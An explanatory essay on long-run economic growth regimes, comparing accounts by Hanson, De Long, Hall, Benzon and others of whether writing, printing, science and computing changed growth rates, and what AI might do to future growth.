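# Information technologies and long-run economic growth, and whether AI would start a new growth regime

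## The question: growth regimes and tools for thinking

The world economy doubled in size about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 900 years when they lived by farming, and about every 15 to 25 years over the past century. Economists and writers on technology disagree about why growth sped up each time. Some credit inventions that made people collectively better at thinking, such as writing, mathematics, printing and the scientific method. If they are right, artificial intelligence (AI), which does some of the thinking itself, may be the next such invention, so the dispute also bears on the next few decades.

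The economist Robin Hanson gives doubling times for long-run growth in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. The oldest follows from population, which grew 400-fold from some 10,000 proto-humans about two million years ago to about 4 million people on the eve of farming. That is between eight and nine doublings, at more than 200,000 years each. Hanson gives 15 years for the industrial economy, which fits the second half of the twentieth century better than the present. World output took 19 years to double to $74 trillion in 2019, as David Roodman points out in an essay for Open Philanthropy. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), and at that rate output would double in about 23 years.

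Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, and its doubling time is how many years it would take to double at its current growth rate. A doubling time of 900 years means growth of less than 0.1% a year. A farming economy growing at that rate would have expanded by little more than 2% in thirty years, too little for anyone living in it to notice. A growth regime, which Hanson calls a growth mode, is a long period in which output grows at a roughly steady rate that differs greatly from the rates before and after it.

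To show how recent the fast-growth regime is, the economist Charles Jones, in *Growth Over the Very Long Run*, maps a million years of human history onto a football field. Farming begins about a yard from the goal line, and the industrial economy fits into the last inch. Growth in the industrial era can be very regular. Jones finds that a line rising 2% a year fits the logarithm of American living standards remarkably well, although individual decades fall above or below it.

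### Estimating output for times without records

Nobody compiled national accounts in antiquity, so every figure for early world output is a reconstruction, usually made by multiplying an estimate of population by an estimate of income per person. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present*, took his population figures from the economist Michael Kremer and had to infer the incomes. He compared the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world income, which start in 1820, with population growth up to the Second World War. Population grew faster when the world was richer, and each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 prices. De Long then used this relationship to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. Because population grew very slowly in the year 1, he inferred that income was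 only a little above the level at which population stops growing.

By this method, 170 million people produced $109 each in the year 1, or $18.5 billion in total. Income per person is so low partly because De Long also adjusts for new kinds of goods. He estimates that about three-quarters of modern spending goes to things that did not exist in 1800, so he adds a fourfold gain in output per person since then. Without this adjustment, income per person in the year 1 is $404. The adjustment raises the growth in total output between 1800 and 2000 from 59-fold to 234-fold, but it does not affect growth before 1800 because it scales all earlier years equally.

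Hanson's 900-year doubling time follows more or less directly from De Long's table. Output rose from $0.51 billion in 5000 BC to $58.7 billion in 1500, nearly seven doublings in 6,500 years, or one every 950 years. Growth was uneven, as output doubled in the five centuries after 1000 BC and shrank by about a fifth between 1100 and 1300.

The method relies on the belief that the farming world was a Malthusian economy, in which extra output feeds extra people, so that income per person stays near subsistence. In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, the economic historian Gregory Clark defines subsistence income as the income at which births equal deaths. If farmers get a better plough, their income rises above that level, more of their children survive, the population grows, each family has less land, and income falls back to where it began. Subsistence in this sense need not mean hunger,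 because a custom of late marriage lowers births and so raises the income at which births equal deaths. In *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"*, DeLong puts technological progress before 1500 at about 5% a century and judges that population growth of 10% a century was enough to cancel it.

Economists usually measure technology in modern economies by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The survey *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes productivity growth as producing more value with the same inputs or fewer. A copying house that produces 50% more books with the same scribes and desks raises its TFP by 50%, while one that doubles its scribes and desks to produce twice as many books leaves its TFP unchanged. Economists cannot calculate TFP for most of the farming age because nobody recorded the hours worked or the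 capital used, so they infer technology from the number of people the land could feed.

Before 1820, the output series is nearly proportional to population, which makes it hard to use for testing the effects of writing or printing. An invention that made townspeople richer without supporting a much larger population would hardly show up in it.

What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) names De Long's series and the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, as the only long-run estimates of world growth that come close to best practice. The two are not independent, which is another weakness in the evidence. Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 population handbook by McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500, and Hanson (1998) notes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that Kremer's figures, which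 De Long used, rest on the same handbook back to 10,000 BC. De Long remarks that agreement among population estimates does not make them correct. The widely used chart in Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* combines World Bank figures from 1990 onwards with growth rates from the Maddison Project back to 1820 and Maddison's older database before that.

Estimates of income in the Roman Empire rest on very little data. According to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*, the Maddison Project's numbers for the year 1 come from a single paper by Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen, who had one wheat price for all of Roman Egypt in that century and three sources for unskilled wages. From these they estimated that the average person consumed the equivalent of 680 kg of wheat a year. If subsistence is 390 kg and that much wheat is worth $400, the average Roman had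 about $700 a year. Clark called Maddison's figures for the years before 1820 "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages". One modeller, commenting under Ben Garfinkel's post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, thought the data so bad that sophisticated mathematics might add little to verbal debate.

These estimates are reliable enough to show the gap between farming and industrial growth. If De Long's output figure for 1500 were wrong by a factor of two, the farming economy would have doubled every 830 or 1,110 years instead of every 950, and industrial growth would still be dozens of times faster. Claims about smaller changes within the farming age, such as faster growth in the centuries after writing appeared, are much less secure, because an error of that size could make such a change appear or disappear in the data.

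### What a tool for thinking improves

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes a hundred single-digit multiplications and a long addition, all of which a schoolchild can do. Without paper, almost nobody can do it, because people forget the partial results before they need them. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* uses this example to argue that greater-than-human intelligence is easy to make with a pencil. The pencil doesn't change the brain, but it greatly raises effective intelligence, which is how well people solve problems with the tools, records and methods they have.

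DeLong writes that people are much smarter when they think together, which requires them to communicate beyond their own village and generation. He lists weak communication of this kind among the reasons for slow progress before 1500, along with small populations, poor schooling and exhaustion.

An information technology here means any means of handling information, from clay tablets to AI. *Smart Policy* (Bostrom 2011) divides cognition into perception, attention, understanding, memory and reasoning. For economic history, it is more useful to classify the tools by what they do, and five functions are worth distinguishing.

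Storage keeps information after the person who knew it has forgotten it or died. Copying and sending bring the same information to more people, farther away. Calculation turns known quantities into new ones by fixed rules. Checking sorts true claims from false ones, for instance by repeating an experiment. Reasoning is choosing a problem, thinking of an explanation and deciding what to try next. The main inventions fit these categories roughly as follows.

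| Technology | Chief function | Other functions |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Storage | Sending, by letter |
| Numerals | Calculation | Storage of quantities |
| Printing | Copying and sending | Checking, since distant readers can compare identical pages |
| Scientific method | Checking | Reasoning, since a failed test rules out an explanation |
| Computers and the internet | Calculation, copying and sending | Storage |
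| AI | Reasoning | Calculation, and finding things in stored text |

The scientific method belongs beside machines and scripts because a procedure can raise effective intelligence just as a device can. *Smart Policy* treats peer-reviewed journals as an advance in "collective cognition", meaning thinking spread over many minds. Checking is listed separately because the other functions work equally well on true and false ideas. A press, for example, copies an error as easily as a fact. DeLong argues that in poor societies, where an elite lived by taking from everyone else, the ideas that won support were those that helped with the taking, whether or not they were true. More storage and copying would not have changed which ideas won support.

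AI is the only one of these tools whose main function is reasoning. All the earlier ones left a person to decide what to write, compute, print or test. AI can help that person by supplying memory and argument on request, or it can replace them, and the two uses may affect growth quite differently.

### Level effects and growth effects

A tool can be very useful without changing the long-run growth rate. If clerks adopt a method of calculation that halves the time they spend on accounts, output grows faster while the method spreads. Once every clerk has learned it, growth returns to its old rate, but from a higher level of output. This is a level effect. A growth effect permanently raises the growth rate itself, as a tool might if it kept making each new discovery easier to reach than the last.

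The gap between a one-time gain and a higher growth rate widens over time. If an economy growing at 2% a year gets a single gain of 10%, after a century it is 10% richer than it would have been. If its growth rate rises to 3% instead, it is more than two and a half times as rich as it would have been. But the two cases can look alike for a while. If the 10% gain is spread over twenty years, growth runs at about 2.5% throughout, which people living through it could mistake for a new regime.

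Such spells can last a long time. Jones (2022) argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that American growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because schooling rose, talent and capital moved to better uses, and a growing share of the world's people went into research. None of these trends can continue forever. In a Malthusian economy, a level effect ends up as a larger population instead. By DeLong's figures, population grows at twice the rate of technology, so a one-time 10% improvement in technology would eventually lead to roughly 20% more people, each about as poor as before.

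Forecasts for AI divide along the same line. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) runs a standard model of the economy and the climate under two assumptions. If AI resembles earlier information and communications technologies, income per person ends the century about 14% higher than it otherwise would. The other assumption is that AI starts a new industrial revolution on the scale of the earlier ones, the first of which raised growth in world income per person from about 2% to 5% a decade. That is a change in the growth rate, but it is far smaller than the sixty-fold speed-up in the growth of total output that Hanson means by the industrial revolution, so people who predict "another industrial revolution" may be predicting very different things.

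### Three accounts of the past, and AI

Foresight Institute sets out an information-first account, in which an advance in handling information preceded each great speed-up in growth, and farming and industry were physical applications of the new knowledge. Hanson argues that only a few extremely rare innovations, such as those behind farming and industry, ever change the growth rate, and that writing and computers were not among them. Roodman and others favour an account in which growth has sped up continuously, because more people find more ideas and more ideas support more people.

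These accounts can overlap. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, writes that continuous acceleration fits the historical record reasonably well, though ambiguously, and that better data might show a mixture of steady acceleration and separate regimes.

Two questions remain. The first is whether growth changed after each of these inventions and, if it did, whether the invention caused the change or a society that was already growing created the demand for it. The second is what AI would do, and whether it would affect the level of output or the growth rate. Answering the first question does not settle the second. Hanson denies that computers changed the growth rate, but he expects machines able to do most human mental work to change it drastically, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Jones thinks growth at the technological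 frontier could slow markedly, but he sees AI as a force in the other direction if it comes to augment or replace human researchers.

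## The view that information technologies came first

*Singularity, part 2*, the essay with the pencil-and-paper example, is the fullest short statement of the information-first account. Foresight Institute (2009) posted it unsigned in February of that year, beside the news that J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, had become the institute's president. Hall almost certainly wrote it. The author mentions training first as a mathematician, and Hall's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a mathematics degree and a 2011 talk called "The Economics of Singularity".

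People usually use "singularity" to mean what would follow the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence able to build a better version of itself, which would build a better one again. Hall dislikes the word because it implies that something becomes infinite in a finite time, whereas he expects such a feedback loop to produce fast exponential growth. He thinks smart people and smart machines matter because they get things done faster and more easily. A large enough rise in intelligence should therefore appear in the growth rate of the world economy, and nobody has to settle whether a given machine is really thinking.

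Hall uses Hanson's estimates, in which growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with the Industrial Revolution. He explains both jumps by feedback. Farmers could live in towns instead of following game, and towns brought permanent buildings, stored food and more trade. Industry added machines that make machines. He also thinks each jump was a "ka-boom", in which an informational "ka" came before the physical "boom". For farming, the ka was writing and its forerunners, such as cave pictures and tally marks. For industry, it was the printing press and science. Hall sees computers and the internet as the ka of a boom still to come, which would extend information technology to most physical and intellectual work.

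In a later post, *What Foresight is about*, the Foresight Institute adds that every past leap depended on a technology that reproduces itself, such as wheat, which yields the seed for more wheat, or machine tools, which make more machine tools. The institute expects the next such technology to be the nanofactory, a hypothetical machine that builds objects molecule by molecule, and calculates that one able to copy itself in a year and a half would be enough for growth of about 70% a year. In this fuller version of the view, information technology makes a new self-copying technology possible, and the copying time determines the pace of growth. An information technology that didn't lead to a self-copying technology could be very useful without changing the growth rate.

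### From two past jumps to the next one

Hanson guessed that the next jump would be about as large as the earlier ones, after which the world economy would double in between a week and a month. Hall finds this hard to believe and also objects on mathematical grounds. If every regime lasted nine doublings and grew 100 times faster than the one before, an industrial regime that doubled every 15 years would last 135 years, its successor 16 months, and the one after that five days. Infinitely many regimes would fit within 137 years, and output would be infinite by the end.

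Hall avoids this by assuming that each speedup is smaller than the last. The speedup factor fell roughly fourfold, from 250 to 60, and another fourfold fall gives 15. An economy that doubles every 15 years would then double every year. Hall puts this as growth rising from about 5% a year to between 70% and 100%. He expects the shift to take around a decade, as the spread of the internet did, and to come in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s. The same rule then gives a factor of about four, followed by one of about one. A factor of one means no speedup, so Hall suggests that the factor levels off there and growth stays exponential.

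Hall also reaches the one-year figure by a separate line of reasoning. Measures of computing and the internet have doubled roughly every year, and he suspects that the growth rate of an information technology predicts the growth rate of the economy that follows. He calls this "a shot in the dark", since nobody can measure how fast tally marks spread, but he is pleased that both methods give one year.

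The agreement is weaker than it looks, because many different rules fit two past jumps of 250-fold and 60-fold. A rule that makes the next jump 60-fold again fits the past no worse, and under that rule output would double every three months. The result also depends on the starting point, since output now doubles in about 23 years rather than 15, and a 15-fold jump from there would give a doubling time of 18 months. Hall's figure is best read as a rough guess that growth could become ten or twenty times faster.

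### The growth of scientific journals

The best quantitative clue for this view comes from the same Hanson paper that the growth regimes come from. Using counts by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, Hanson reports that the number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. At that rate, the number of journals would grow about a thousandfold in 150 years. Output growth sped up too, but output would have grown only about sixfold in that time if it doubled every 58 years, the pace one of Hanson's models gives for 1730 to 1903. In the twentieth century, output also came to double about every 15 years.

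Hanson looked for such a match because a new way of growing that starts in a small corner of the economy can grow fast for a long time before anyone notices it in the total. Suppose that 1% of an economy doubles every 15 years while the other 99% doubles every century. After fifty years the fast part is still only about 7% of the whole, and it takes about 117 years to overtake the rest. Total growth then climbs towards the fast part's rate. A candidate for the source of industrial growth is therefore something that was already doubling every 6 to 15 years before industry took over, as journals were. Hanson suggests that the new element may have been knowledge spreading through networks of specialists who write for one another, whereas seeds and tools had previously spread from neighbour to neighbour.

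He adds that the evidence suggests this "only weakly", and his caution is justified. Price's counts include several growth rates, so one of them was likely to match. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, the number of American engineers every 10, and the number of journals every 30 between about 1650 and 1750. The match also depends on the model. The 15-year figure comes from Hanson's simpler model, which adds several exponential curves together. In the version he prefers, the economy is still partway through a slow transition to an industrial doubling time of about 6 years. Journals grew too slowly to match that, so he has to use some broader measure of scientific activity instead. And by his own account, most things that grow faster than the economy slow down before the economy catches up with them.

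Still, the journals are useful evidence about whether information technologies or economic growth came first. A roughly sixfold rise in output could hardly have produced a thousandfold rise in journals by itself, although a new kind of publication that starts from almost nothing can grow quickly for a while in any economy. The timing also fits the economic historian Joel Mokyr's argument that industry grew out of an earlier change in how Europeans pursued useful knowledge. It gives much less support to the case for printing, because European printers had been at work for three centuries by 1750 and output was still doubling only once a century.

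### Ranks of thought and faster communication

Other writers have reached similar views. The essayist Peter Saint-Andre (2004), in *Phase Shifts*, replied to Hanson that growth cannot jump without a change in how people preserve their thoughts, which they did first in language, then in writing, then in print. He expects electronic storage to be the next such change. On his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly lists the major transitions by how people organise information, from language through writing, printing and science to industrial production and then universal communication. Kelly thus counts industry as another informational change, whereas Hall treats it as the physical result of one.

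The linguist David Hays and the cultural theorist William Benzon worked out the most detailed version of this view in *The Evolution of Cognition* (1990). They divide history into four "ranks", each with its own way of forming abstract ideas and a medium that makes it routine. In *Mind-Culture Coevolution* (2014), Benzon pairs speech with metaphor, writing with definition (explaining words by other words), calculation with the algorithm, and computing with control over which algorithm runs when. He dates the four ranks very roughly to 50,000, 5,000, 500 and 50 years ago, and identifies the second with farming societies and the third with industrial ones.

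Hays and Benzon disagree with Hall about printing. In *Why the printing press didn't drive either the Scientific or the Industrial Revolution* (2025), a post on his blog New Savanna, Benzon points out that a printed page gives a reader nothing that a handwritten page does not, since both are rows of letters on a flat surface. He thinks the press spread existing ideas, while decimal arithmetic changed how people reasoned. Its procedures spell out every step and always work, so clerks who add the same column get the same total and can find each other's mistakes. Hays and Benzon argue that this prepared people for experimental science, in which different observers check a theory much as clerks check a sum.

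Their scheme includes a delay between the invention of an information technology and its full use, which helps explain some dates that would otherwise not fit. Writing first appeared in societies of the first rank and only later became the medium in which the second rank thought. Thinkers of the second rank devised the notation and rules of arithmetic, and thinkers of the third learned to exploit them. But the delay also weakens the explanation. Indian and Islamic mathematicians had decimal numerals for centuries before Europeans adopted them, so the numerals alone cannot explain why the change came in Europe.

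Benzon also uses ranks of thought to explain growth within a regime. He writes on New Savanna (2020) that the growth of the Industrial Revolution reflects third-rank thought. In New Savanna's *Stagnation and Beyond* (2019), he suggests that a set of mental tools opens up a limited range of discoveries. As people use up that range, each further discovery takes more effort, until someone creates a new set of tools. He interprets the recent fall in research productivity, the growth in technology per unit of research effort, as a sign that the current range is running out. He offers no new data, and the fall also fits the simpler explanation that the easy discoveries came first. But his version implies that a new rank of thought should make research productivity rise again, which can be checked.

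Benzon admits that the theory explains little about how one rank gives way to the next, and extracts from Hays's book on the history of technology suggest that influence runs both ways. In one extract (New Savanna, *Knowledge*, 2018), Hays writes that the changes in technology between ranks seem inexplicable without changes in thinking. In another (New Savanna, *Effects of energy increase in technological evolution*, 2019), he writes that a society with more energy to use develops different ways of thinking in the long run. If more energy changes how people think, the information-first order is at best a partial explanation.

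The economist Philip Trammell sees a gradual link between information and growth. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, he explains why a country cannot speed up research without limit by hiring more researchers. Even an unlimited number of engineers could improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes, because people exchange ideas slowly and each has only a faint grasp of what the others are doing. Language, writing and the internet all reduced this delay between minds, which Trammell calls latency, and he thinks this has helped growth all along. Neural networks might reduce it much faster, because one could build a single mind several times larger instead of hiring several people who must talk to each other. On a common reading of the Renaissance, books, letters and trade fairs likewise linked enough Europeans for ideas to build on one another,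 although individuals became no cleverer.

Trammell's argument explains why information technology should help growth, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden change of regime, since steady improvements in communication would produce steady gains.

### What the view predicts

Bergman (2007), in *Information is the Basis for Economic Growth*, asks why growth took off around 1820, and which of the earlier changes, such as printing, the Renaissance and the scientific method, were causes and which were outcomes. World history can't settle this, because it contains only two big jumps in growth, and at any time people had some information technology invented within the previous few thousand years. Saint-Andre's claim that every jump needs a new information technology is therefore almost impossible to refute from the order of events alone. Testing the view requires more specific predictions.

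The most basic objection is about dates, and farming is difficult to fit. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and in Hanson's models it dominates world growth from shortly after 5000 BC. The earliest known writing appeared more than a thousand years after that date. Hall keeps information technology first by counting cave pictures and tally marks, but those are tens of thousands of years old, and growth stayed at the hunters' pace for most of that time. A theory that allows a delay of twenty thousand years in one case and three hundred in another can fit nearly any date. It would be more convincing if its defenders could say in advance how long the delay should be, and why.

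If the technology causes growth, places that adopt it early should also pull ahead of similar places that do not. This is a better test than the worldwide order of events because it provides many cases to compare instead of one. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar has applied it to early printing in Europe. But prosperous towns attract printers, so a town with a press may have been growing anyway. Also, a one-time gain of 20% would be only a level effect, while the information-first view requires a lead that keeps widening unless the neighbours adopt the technology.

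Song China had movable type some four centuries before Gutenberg, and Rome had a large literate class and long-distance letters, but neither made the transition to a new growth regime. These cases are consistent with the claim that information technology is necessary for such a transition, but they count against the claim that it is sufficient. A defender can answer that something else was missing, but that answer is worth little unless historians could have identified the missing element without already knowing which places industrialised.

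A rival explanation is that growth sped up first and created the need for new information technologies. According to *The Information Society and the Information Economy*, the sociologist James Beniger argued in *The Control Revolution* that an industrial economy cannot run without a huge apparatus for processing information. Railways, unlike caravans, need timetables and clerks. If he is right, new ways of handling information should cluster just after growth speeds up, and appear first in the industries with the most goods and people to keep track of. Both explanations can be true, either of different inventions or of the same invention at different times.

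Finally, Hall's version implies that if the pace of computing predicts the later pace of the economy, world growth should rise from about 3% a year to near 70% before 2050. Computing hardware had already been doubling every one to two years for decades when Hanson wrote in 2000, but economic growth has not yet risen to match.

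## The view that only farming and industry changed the growth rate

Hanson, whose growth estimates Hall borrowed, interprets them differently. He writes in IEEE Spectrum that the innovations behind farming and industry, whatever they were, were far more potent than "fire, writing, computers, or plastics". Economic growth did not speed up after computing arrived, which is a problem for Hall but is what Hanson would expect, since he thinks most innovations leave the growth rate unchanged.

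Hanson's evidence comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he first wrote in 1998 and revised until December 2000. The paper fits curves to two million years of output to see whether a few steady growth rates can describe it.

### Fitting two million years of output

Hanson used De Long's series but replaced its population figures for dates before 10,000 BC, which came from a 1960 article, with two from a newer study of genetic evidence. Those two figures are about 10,000 people around 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The May 2000 version of Hanson's paper has 54 data points. It measures output as the number of people that output could support at subsistence, so for most of the period the series is close to a population count.

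The simpler of Hanson's two models adds several exponential curves together, and the slowest makes up nearly all of the total until a faster one overtakes it. He chose the starting sizes and growth rates that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output. Four curves gave an average error of 1.8%. The best-fitting hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate rises as it gets bigger, had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

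Those percentages must be errors in the logarithm of output, because output in De Long's data falls by a fifth between 1100 and 1300 and no smooth curve could follow that to within 2%. The errors in output itself are much larger. The four exponential curves also fit better partly because they have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three.

One of the four curves, which doubles every 58 years, has no obvious meaning. It is the largest of the four from 1730 to 1903, a period that covers the classic Industrial Revolution. Hanson thinks it is there only because the change from farming to industry took longer than simply adding the curves together allows. Dropping it makes the fit visibly much worse.

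To allow a gradual transition without inventing a regime for it, he replaced addition with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which economists use to describe how easily one thing can replace another:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old regime, y is the output of the new one, and a sets how abruptly the economy moves between them. When a is 1, total output is x + y. For any a above 0, total output grows at a weighted average of the two regimes' growth rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new regime.

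When the new regime is a tenth as large as the old one, its weight is 9% if a is 1. If a is 2.4, its weight is only 0.4%, so it hardly affects total growth until it has nearly caught up, and then it takes over quickly. If a is 0.094, its weight is already 45%, but it will climb towards 100% very slowly. If a is infinite, the economy switches at once to whichever regime is larger. As a approaches 0, both weights stay near 50% and the transition never finishes.

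Three curves combined in this way have as many adjustable numbers as four added curves, and they fit slightly better, with an average error of 1.7%. The May 2000 version gives these results:

| Regime | Doubling time, four curves added | Largest from | Doubling time, three curves in CES form | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
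| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unexplained | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the move to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. Hanson interprets a value above 1 as a sign that the new way of producing replaced the old one, and a value below 1 as a sign that the two helped each other. Hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques improved farming. According to the formula, farming's weight in total growth took about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, and industry's will take about 430 years, from roughly 1800 to 2230. Measured in doublings of the economy, however, industry arrived much more gradually. The farming transition took less than three doublings of the farming economy, while the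 industrial one takes nearly seventy doublings at industry's full speed.

### The forecast

Hanson forecasts the next regime by assuming that it will resemble earlier ones in how much faster it grows and in how much the economy grows before it arrives. In the CES version of his model, hunting, farming and industry each grew about 150 to 240 times as fast as what came before. For hunting, he compares growth with that of the brains of the largest-brained animals, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The version that adds four curves gives 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years, a much wider range because the jumps between the curves differ more.

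Hanson's dates are less precise. If the industrial regime lasts for as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the CES version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both past when he wrote. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the date is 2072. In his illustration of such a transition, the change first appears in the growth figures in 2041, and within six years output multiplies by more than it had from two million BC to 2040.

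Hanson's forecast became more extreme over time. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) predicted a doubling time of between one month and four years, starting within about fifty years. A sum of four curves still gave a similar range in 2000. But his May 2000 abstract gives a doubling time of weeks, and in the December 2000 revision he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time in days. The estimates of past output barely changed in the meantime. The longer doubling times disappeared mainly because he came to prefer the CES version.

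### Why most innovations stay within a regime

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson compares the world economy to complex devices such as tractors, which have thousands of parts. Even a large improvement in one part usually improves the whole only a little, and each further improvement to that part adds less. Doubling a computer's power, for example, barely makes it better for typing letters. He argues that the world economy is the largest system of interacting parts that people have made, so it should improve the most smoothly. Hanson finds that no single technology had much effect on world growth between 1950 and 2003, despite enormous technical change. Even a very radical advance in manufacturing would do little more than lower costs in a sector that makes up less than a tenth of American output.

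Within a growth regime, people use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds it up. Hanson thinks these effects roughly balance. In the 2000 paper he adds that nearly all of the thousands of large changes in economic history either mattered little or would have happened at about the same time and size anyway because of the regime already under way. Very rarely, a fast-growing process avoids the usual slowdown and reorganises the economy so thoroughly that everything else comes to grow at the same pace.

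Hanson can accept that writing was extremely useful, because in his view whatever scribes contributed was part of a farming economy's normal growth.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on writing and science

In 2008 Hanson debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a machine that can redesign itself to improve extremely fast. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" is slang for such a burst of improvement.

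Yudkowsky sees history as a series of searches for good designs, by natural selection among genes and by people among ideas. Most discoveries, such as a better wing, do not change how the search works, but a few do. Sexual reproduction let evolution recombine genes. Yudkowsky gives writing and science as the human examples, although he thinks they changed the brain's workings only slightly. He wrote that after such a change "everything proceeds faster from there".

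Hanson replied that if changes to the search method matter most, growth should have sped up most with the beginning of human culture, less with writing and science, and less again with anything else. The record instead shows three jumps of similar size, with the first humans, farming and industry. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but Hanson found it implausible that writing caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. He thinks people began to farm once they had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He also argued that scientific ways of thinking had appeared in many times and places without being especially useful. He guessed that industry depended on networks of science-like specialists, which could form only when the economy was large and dense enough.

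Yudkowsky accepted that farming came first, though he admitted that he had not thought of it as a major innovation. He suggested that farming multiplied the number of people, and that tax collectors took the surplus, which paid for governments, cities and full-time specialists. People in the cities then invented writing, which he traced in a later post to the records of debt that regular trade requires. He suspected that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject adds more than a hundred farmers who think about it now and then. On this account, farming contributed to the growth of knowledge largely through what it led to.

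He also objected to measuring growth by output and population, arguing that they respond late and irregularly to new knowledge. Wolves that hunt 20% better but need 10% more food may decline in number, and a better weapon may reduce the human population. He wanted to measure how fast useful information accumulates instead. Hanson answered that ideas that cannot be connected to the historical record need other data to support them. Yudkowsky said that he was making only rough qualitative predictions, for which a loose fit was enough.

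The evidence on growth rates favors Hanson's side of this exchange. In De Long's series, output doubled about every 960 years in the fourth millennium BC and about every 1,080 years in the third, after scribes in Mesopotamia had begun to write. The figures are too rough to rule out a modest effect from writing, but a jump comparable to the one from farming would be visible in them.

His argument is weaker for science. He prefers networks of specialists as the explanation, but these networks are a new way of copying, sending and checking knowledge, and his best evidence for them was the growth of journals. The disagreement is therefore about whether the habit of testing ideas or the organisation of the people who tested them made the difference, and either would count as an information technology in the broad sense.

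Hanson also asked Yudkowsky why the next change to the search method should cause a speedup if earlier changes did not coincide with speedups. Yudkowsky's answer is that science only gives the brain better instructions and leaves the brain itself unchanged, whereas a machine that rewrote itself would have no such fixed part. History can't settle this, because no earlier invention has rewritten itself in this way.

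### How well the method holds up

The number of regimes depends on the oldest and worst data. A mailing-list message, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, reproduces the CES results from an earlier draft of Hanson's paper, which had two regimes before farming. One had a doubling time of 1.37 million years and the other 130,000 years, so growth sped up only about tenfold between them. The May 2000 version combined the two, and every remaining jump was more than a hundredfold. Because this pattern appeared when Hanson replaced a few prehistoric population figures, it is not a strong basis for a forecast. The later figures are not very solid either. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* quotes the compilers of the handbook behind many of them, who insisted that they had not pulled numbers out of the sky, then added "Well, not often".

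Fitted to the same data, the two formulas give next doubling times that differ about a hundredfold. The CES version gives around two weeks, while the sum of four curves allows four years. The CES version's total squared error is only 8.5% smaller, which is little reason to prefer it. Hanson's best argument for it is that it doesn't need the 58-year regime, which nobody can identify.

That gain has a drawback, because the CES version dates industry's dominance to 2020. Much of what people call the industrial economy, including most twentieth-century factories, must then belong to the "old" regime. The CES version also assigns industry a doubling time that the world has never reached. By the formula, output should now be growing at nearly 6% a year, and the rate should still be rising. In De Long's series, growth was 5.9% a year in the 1960s and 4.1% in the 1990s, and the International Monetary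 Fund expects 3.1% for 2026. De Long's adjustment for new goods would add about 0.7 percentage points to that last figure, leaving it two points below the formula's rate.

Hanson could reply that the main errors in his fit are swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so a slow half-century is no surprise. That is fair, but it means nobody could test his 6.3-year doubling estimate for a very long time, and his forecast that the economy will double in weeks depends on that estimate.

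Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The model that adds four curves together forecast a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, impressively close to the 37-fold rise in De Long's series. Hanson prefers the CES model, which forecast a 22-fold rise and put industry's dominance around 2060. Its estimate of industry's doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concludes that his method estimates growth rates better than dates.

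Applying his rule to an earlier transition gives a similar result. Someone in 1700 who knew only the hunting and farming regimes would have expected farming to last for as many doublings as hunting had, until after the year 3200, and output to double about every four years after that. In the 1960s, the fastest decade so far, output grew at a rate that would double it in twelve years. The forecast would have been right that a vast speedup was possible, but the predicted growth would have been about three times too fast and the predicted date more than a thousand years too late.

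Hanson proposed another test in a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*. Many archaeologists used to believe in a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, which does not fit his sequence of growth regimes. He predicted that growth rose smoothly from around 100,000 years ago to the full pace of farming about 5,000 years ago. He cited as support reports that hunters in South Africa made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that people at a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already lived much like later villagers.

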